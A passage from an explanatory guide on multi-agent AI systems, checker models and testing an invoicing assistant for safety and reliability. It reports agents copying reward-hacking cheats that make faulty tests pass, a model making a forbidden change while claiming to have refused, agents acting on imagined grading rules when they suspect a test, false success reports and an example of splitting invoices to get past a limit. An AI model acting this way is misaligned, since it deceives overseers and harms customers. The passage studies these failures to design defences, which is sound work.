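A company may also split work among its own agents. In 2025, Cemri and colleagues offered an influential taxonomy of how this goes wrong. As Albayaydh and colleagues summarise it, the taxonomy has fourteen kinds of failure in three groups: unclear specifications, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking of results. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) reports that the taxonomy is based on more than 1,600 records of runs. But a list of failures in teams of agents can't show whether a single agent would have done better, because that requires comparing the two on the same tasks.

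Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made such a comparison between a single agent and four kinds of team, using nine models from 2025. They gave each team the same tools and total number of steps as the single agent. These are their results on four of six benchmarks.

| Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
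| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office work | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Planning in a Minecraft-like game | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Teams did well in finance because the agents could search regulatory filings, news and other sources in parallel. In the game, each step depended on the one before. A single agent could make a wall in three moves, while a team divided the job into looking up the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting, although only crafting needed its own agent. The teams then used their steps to send messages. On software repairs, every kind of team did slightly to moderately worse than a single agent.

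In the same experiments, agents working separately "amplified errors" by a factor of 17.2, and teams with a coordinator by a factor of 4.4. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused. The share of tasks that failed rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* repeats the 17.2 and 4.4 figures but mistakenly credits them to Cemri.

Many reported advantages of teams come from the extra computation. A team of five produces at least five answers, so it should be compared with one model that answers five times and takes a vote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies for this effect. Of 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer, 53 showed no advantage over repeated answers. In one of the studies, by Choi and colleagues, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, and five agents that debated reached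 71.5%. But a simple vote on the answers those agents gave before the debate reached 74.7%, so the debate lowered accuracy.

A little algebra shows how discussion can do that. Let p be the share of agents that start out right. In each round, suppose a wrong agent switches to the right answer with probability u, and a right agent switches to a wrong one with probability v. The share of right agents then changes by

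```
(1 − p)u − pv
```

which is negative whenever p is above u/(u + v). If u is 0.3 and v is 0.1, discussion helps a team that starts below 75% and harms one that starts above it. Real agents are more likely to switch when more of their peers disagree, so the model is crude, but it suggests why better models may gain less from debate.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that, with equal reasoning budgets, a single agent matched or beat five team designs unless it had trouble using all the text it was given. Agents that have all read the same text can add more reasoning about it, but they can't give each other new information. A team is easier to justify when its members hold different evidence, though they still have to share it properly. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided a puzzle's clues among agents running an open model, the answers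 they reached through debate were less accurate than random guessing among the four options.

A single agent can invoice three customers, but investigating why forty have stopped paying might need a team, since each agent could take ten customers and wouldn't need the others' results.

### Cheating that spreads

Agents that see each other's work can pick up behavior as well as information. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. Agents were instructed not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty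 test pass.

In team conditions, the agents could open a record of their teammates' programs, usually with labels showing whether the system had accepted each one. The figures below come from several experiments with one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
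| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Agents may treat the label as permission, since changing only the label changed how many of them copied the same code. The record also gives them a method that works, which would explain why they copied cheats that the reviewer had rejected. A single sentence could also lead agents to cheat without any example. When Vaid told lone agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that saw an empty record without that sentence.

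The habit partly carried over. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier one's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheating neighbours were not randomly assigned in later rounds, so this gap is weaker evidence of causation than the results of the experiments with labels. The gap also depended on the problem, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second one.

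Warnings helped if they came early. After an honest agent pointed out the faulty test in the team's chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one the system had already accepted.

These rates won't transfer directly to office work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem, and no honest program could pass. Results also differed greatly between models. Several other OpenAI models copied accepted cheats, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In another study Vaid mentions, an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5, so choosing a particular model isn't a dependable safeguard.

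In invoicing, for example, if the server rejects invoices above 5,000 euros, an agent could split a 6,000-euro bill in two and get both halves through. Other agents reading the shared log would then find a way around the limit marked as successful. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems also had a shared message board. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it has passed tests the agents can't see. Removing rejected work from the log seems sensible too, but nobody in these experiments tried it.

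### A second model as a checker

Companies often have another model review the first one's work. Suppose the assistant gets 10% of invoices wrong and the checker misses 20% of wrong invoices. If the misses have nothing to do with what made the assistant err, only 2% of invoices end up wrong. But some errors may come from a belief that both models share, such as a wrong rule about sales tax, and the checker will approve all of those. Let e be the assistant's error rate, s the share of its errors that both models would make, and m the checker's miss rate on the others. The share of invoices still wrong after the check is

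```
e × (s + (1 − s) × m)
```

| Errors that both models share | Wrong after a check that misses 20% of the others | Wrong after a check that misses 5% of the others |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| 60% | 6.8% | 6.2% |

With 60% shared, even a checker that caught everything else would leave 6% of invoices wrong.

Models share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate, and counted a judgement as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. Kohli measured the overlap with a formula from survey statistics, in which k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r are worth k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes. An r of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means the judges are always wrong together. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth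 about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected from independent judges with the same error rates. The test was harsh, because people also disagree about many of the sentence pairs.

For a pair of models, the formula gives 1.4 votes at that correlation. Choosing a checker from another developer helps a little. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 model-and-prompt combinations to check product data, measured correlations of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, which would make a pair worth 1.3 and 1.5 votes respectively. Its panel still beat every individual judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), by contrast, a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model alone scored 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong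 answer. Better models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more similar errors.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested AI reviewers by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Two separate reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than from using two different models.

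A checker can be useful even when it runs on the same model as the agents it checks. In Vaid's experiments, the reviewer shared a model with the agents that cheated readily, yet it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The reviewer only had to decide whether a finished program was acceptable, and it had no failing test of its own to get past.

A checker also does better with evidence that the first model didn't have or didn't write. If the assistant tells its checker that Ames has paid because the agency says so, both rely on the same claim. The checker should get the bank statement instead. For a question this simple, a few lines of code can compare the amounts without a second model.

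## Testing whether the system is safe enough and still useful

Counting only completed tasks is a poor way to evaluate the whole system. For example, a test that checks only the final balance would pass a run in which the assistant charges Ames twice and then refunds one payment. Counting only harm is also a poor method, because an assistant that refuses every request would cause no harm.

### Measuring harm and usefulness together

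*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) tested nine models on 20 tasks in simulated customer-service and IT departments. A program compared the whole database before and after each run. In one task, the agent had to wait for a board's approval before making a change. Agents did damage in 58 of the published runs of this task, but the benchmark passed 21 of those 58 because its success checks covered only the fields that the goal mentioned. The agents had altered other fields, such as the description and the closing notes. In 12 of 16 runs, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change while stating that it had refused.

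*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four recent models on 50 tasks at two simulated banks, and each model attempted each task eight times. In one task, the models charged a customer the same processing fees twice in 27 of 32 attempts. On nine tasks where payments needed approval, Grok 4.7 never broke the approval rules, while the other three models broke them in 18% to 27% of the attempts in which they paid. But Grok completed the fewest single-turn tasks, 34% compared with 55% for GPT-6.1 Sol. A company that looked at only one of these scores could easily pick the wrong model for its purpose.

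For the invoicing assistant, the company could record five things in every test run.

| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed | Runs with the right invoices, the right summary and no other changes |
| Unwanted side effects | Every change the task didn't call for, even if the assistant reversed it later |
| Severity | What each unwanted effect would cost, and whether anyone could undo it |
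| Human time | Minutes spent answering questions, approving, checking and repairing |
| False reports of success | Final reports that don't match the recorded effects |

Severity is the hardest to score. On Khurdi's scale, a run that wrongly reassigned 189 cases counted as low severity, because the scale rates the kind of change, not the number of records affected. Estimating the cost in euros avoids this problem, though some estimates, such as the cost of losing a customer, will be guesses.

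### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers write pass^k for the chance that all of k attempts at a task succeed, and pass@k for the chance that at least one does. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

```
pass^k = p^k
pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
```

If each of eight independent attempts has a 90% chance of success, all eight succeed 43% of the time (pass^k), while at least one almost certainly succeeds (pass@k). The pass@k measure is useful when someone can pick out the good attempt, as with a proof that a program can check. For invoices, pass^k is the right measure because customers receive the bad attempts too.

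Rupawalla estimates pass^k by calculating, for each task, the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes, then averaging those shares over the tasks. For a task with six successes in eight attempts, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 54%.

An agent with an average success rate of 90% could also be one that always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and always fails at the rest. Its average pass^8 would then be 90% too. The company can find the tasks that always fail and give them to an employee, which it can't do when failures are random.

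Current models show a mix of the two patterns. In the table, the business tasks come from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), the audits from *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), and the banking tasks from Rupawalla. In the banking tasks, a simulated colleague answers questions and changes instructions.

| Test | Model | Average success | Success in every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
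| Business tasks, 20 attempts | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Business tasks, 20 attempts | Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |
| Financial audits, 8 attempts | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% |
| Financial audits, 8 attempts | GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% |
| Banking, 8 attempts | Claude Opus 5.5 | 44% | 8% |
| Banking, 8 attempts | GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5% | 20% |

If Opus 5 had the same independent chance of succeeding on every business task, it would succeed 20 times in a row on only 0.03% of them. Its failures must therefore be concentrated in particular tasks. Qwen succeeded at least once on 89% of the same tasks, so it can do most of them, but not reliably.

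In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured more than repeated success, using twelve metrics that cover consistency between runs, robustness to faults and rephrased instructions, agents' ability to predict their own failures, and safety. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Overall reliability improved only a little, moderately on a customer-service benchmark and hardly at all on a benchmark of general research tasks. Agents' stated confidence became a better match for their results, and serious violations became rarer. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

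The overall score leaves out safety, because averaging it in would make an agent look good even if it behaved well 99% of the time and caused a catastrophe the other 1%. The consistency score needs similar care, since an agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent. The customer-service results come from 26 tasks, and the newest models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors.

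### A test procedure

The company could test the invoicing assistant like this.

1. **Copy the services.** The test needs its own accounts, payment service and mail server, with no link to the live ones. A program resets them before each run, because an invoice left over from the first attempt would change the second.
2. **Record effects where they happen.** The copied servers log every charge, invoice and email. The host's log can't replace these records, because a host that loses a reply doesn't know what the server did.
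3. **Include tasks that should end without a call.** If Cole has no unbilled work, the right number of invoices for Cole is zero. These tasks expose an assistant that always acts, and the ordinary tasks expose one that always refuses.
4. **Inject faults.** The tester deliberately drops replies, delays requests and changes values. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in live use.
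5. **Add hostile content.** Boyd's note belongs in the test, and so does an attacker who can revise it after each failure, since fixed attacks make defences look better than they are.
6. **Repeat every task.** Eight attempts per task are enough to estimate pass^8, though only roughly.
7. **Change one safeguard at a time.** Running the same tasks with and without a safeguard shows what it prevents and what it costs.

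*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) shows why the last step needs more than one measure. Xu built a small system with permission checks, a lasting record of each action, idempotency keys, a check after every crash, and a sealed log. Xu then compared it with simpler versions, giving every version the same recorded model responses. When Xu crashed the system or replayed requests, the full version never repeated an effect in 200 trials, while each simpler version did so in 117. Xu then turned off only the check after a crash. The system still produced no duplicates, so counting only duplicates would have suggested that the check was useless. But in all 100 trials where the crash followed the effect, the system could no longer tell whether the action had happened.

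The full version handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the version with no safeguards. It also did not mark an action as finished without a log entry, so when Xu made log writes fail, 75 of 100 trials ended unresolved. The lower speed is easily enough for an invoicing system, but the company has to decide whether the assistant should stop when the log is down. It probably should for payments.

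### What injected faults have shown

Agents notice an error message much more reliably than a wrong value. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on its Loud/Quiet benchmark, which injects one fault per run into 24 multi-step tasks. When a tool returned an explicit error, the models treated it as a problem in 91.3% of cases. When it returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number 20% to 60% off, they did so in 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call had worked. Telling two of the models to check every result made no measurable difference. *AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar gap: agents passed about 92% of tests with failed calls and 48% of tests with bad data.

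The models Kraishan tested, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, are no longer the strongest, but the results show why such a test should also measure how much runs vary without any fault. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Runs with a timeout, a renamed field or a wrong value matched a fault-free run about 60% of the time, so someone who expected a perfect match would have blamed the faults for ordinary variation. Only removing a tool clearly lowered the match rate, to 39.9%.

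AgentChaos injects faults into the replies of the language model itself. Success fell by up to about 50 percentage points, with the largest drop in a system that passed coding work through a pipeline. A single agent with tools lost less than one point, although on a different benchmark. Cutting a reply short did more harm than a server error, because agents retry after an error but treat the shortened reply as complete.

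*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with tool faults based on problems that developers had reported in 1,774 MCP projects. Average task scores fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger of two open models kept no greater share of its score than the smaller one. However, about 91% of the faults were permanent, which may explain the difference from Rabanser and colleagues, who injected faults with a probability of 20% and found that most models coped well. When a fault is permanent, even a perfect agent can often do no more than report the broken tool, so a company should score an honest report of failure separately from a wrong invoice.

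### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a harmful event has probability p in each run and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n
```

The shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. It is inaccurate for very small tests, giving a limit of 60% after five clean runs when the exact limit is 45%. From about 60 runs, it is close enough. After 300 clean runs, the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. If one run fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

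In the earlier calculation, live write access paid for itself if fewer than one run in 50 produced a wrong invoice. Showing that the error rate is that low would take about 150 runs with no wrong invoices. Leaking the customer list once in 12,500 runs would cancel the saving, and ruling out a leak rate that high would take about 37,500 runs with no leaks.

For the leak, testing the limit takes much less work than testing the model. A program can send requests with hundreds of wrong addresses directly to the mail server and confirm that the server refuses them all. If the server accepts only the finance department's address, the result holds for any model, and the remaining risk is a mistake in the rule or a route that nobody thought to test.

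Small tests also miss harm that is fairly common. Claude Opus 4.6 did damage in 5 of 32 runs of Khurdi's approval task, so a single trial would have missed it 84% of the time. It takes about 18 runs to bring the chance of seeing no damage below 5%. Khurdi found no task on which any model did damage every time, so a list of dangerous tasks based on one trial each would have been badly incomplete. Khurdi designed the tasks to provoke damage, so the rates are a poor guide to how often damage occurs in ordinary work.

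The 3/n rule also assumes that the test runs resemble the live ones. A thousand error-free runs on the November invoices don't bound the error rate for a customer who pays in another currency.

### Where a clean test can mislead

A model may behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. In a trial run of one of Rupawalla's tasks, Gemini considered posting a single credit of $204 but split it into two, reasoning that "the evaluator must see two DEPOSIT transactions". The customer lost nothing, but Gemini had followed an imagined grading rule instead of the instructions. Another agent described an email as "likely planted". After such cases, Rupawalla removed some of the obvious signs of a test. An agent that expects traps may be more careful in the test than in live use, so the company should use realistic records and compare the test results with the first live runs.

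Simulated services are often unrealistically fast and reliable. The copied mail server accepts every message at once, and the simulated colleague answers in seconds and never misreads a question. Replaying delays and errors from the live services helps, but only with faults that somebody noticed. *FailureAtlas* (2026) points out that silent failures return a normal success code and pass health checks, so developers seldom report them. Any mix of faults based on developers' reports, including the one from MCP projects, therefore probably contains too few wrong values, which agents handle worst.

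The answer key can be wrong as well. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks in their customer-service benchmark because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

### Watching and stopping the live system

After release, the company needs to be able to trace a call through every system it touches. The host can give each run an identifier and send it with every request, and the accounting and mail servers can store it beside the invoice number and the idempotency key. When Ames complains about a bill, an employee can find the instruction, the approval and the call that produced the bill. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes software that puts model calls, tool calls and messages between agents into a single record.

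The log should also name the program that wrote each message. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the host then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

Ordinary alerts react to error codes, so they miss a duplicate invoice that the server accepted without an error. The company needs alerts on outcomes, such as two charges for one invoice, a total that differs from the recorded work, or a report of success that doesn't match the accounts. Each alert should go to somebody with the authority to stop the system.

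Rate limits cap how much damage accumulates before that person acts. If the assistant can issue ten invoices a minute and the employee on duty responds after half an hour, 300 wrong invoices may go out. With a limit of 20 an hour, at most 20 would. The server has to count invoices across all runs, because otherwise an assistant could issue 20 in each of a hundred runs.

Closing the host doesn't stop everything the assistant has started. Emails may still be waiting in an outbox, and another company's agent may still be working on a debt. A proper stop makes the gateway refuse the assistant's calls, cancels the assistant's tokens, holds queued messages and cancels delegated tasks. Employees keep their own access so they can check which calls took effect and correct them. The assistant's credentials must not be able to lift the stop, and the company should practise using the stop.

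Testing continues after release, since a new model or a changed tool can invalidate earlier results. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends fault tests at least monthly, with written acceptance criteria. AWS also advises companies to block releases that handle failures worse than before and to add failures from live operation to the test set.

### Choosing between read-only, approved writes and free writes

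Suppose the company tests three versions of the invoicing assistant on 125 tasks, with eight attempts at each, and has employees do the same 1,000 jobs by hand for comparison. With read-only access, the assistant drafts the invoices and an employee enters them. With approved writes, it issues each invoice after an employee approves it. With free writes, it issues invoices without approval. An employee's time costs 50 cents a minute, and a wrong invoice costs 200 euros. The figures are invented.

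| | By hand | Read-only | Approved writes | Free writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the assistant completed correctly | – | 970 | 950 | 940 |
| Tasks correct in all eight attempts | – | 112 | 103 | 96 |
| Runs in which a wrong invoice reached a customer | 5 | 5 | 6 | 15 |
| False reports of success | – | 10 | 9 | 14 |
| Leaks of the customer list | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Employee time per run, including repairs | 10 min | 6 min | 3 min | 1 min |
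| Cost of that time per run | €5.00 | €3.00 | €1.50 | €0.50 |
| Cost of wrong invoices per run | €1.00 | €1.00 | €1.20 | €3.00 |
| Total cost per run | €6.00 | €4.00 | €2.70 | €3.50 |

Approved writes cost least here, but free writes would be cheaper if correcting a wrong invoice cost less than about 111 euros. The gap between 6 and 15 wrong invoices could also be due to chance. If the two versions were equally accurate and the runs independent, a gap at least that large would appear about 8% of the time.

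Finding no leaks in 1,000 runs doesn't show that leaks are rare enough, because the upper limit on the leak rate is still about 0.3%. At 50,000 euros per leak, the expected loss could be as high as 150 euros per run, far more than any version saves. The company therefore has to use permissions to prevent leaks, whichever version it picks.

It could also let the assistant issue invoices without approval when they match the recorded work, and have it ask for approval of the rest. This would need a separate test, because the table doesn't show how many of the 15 wrong invoices matched the record.
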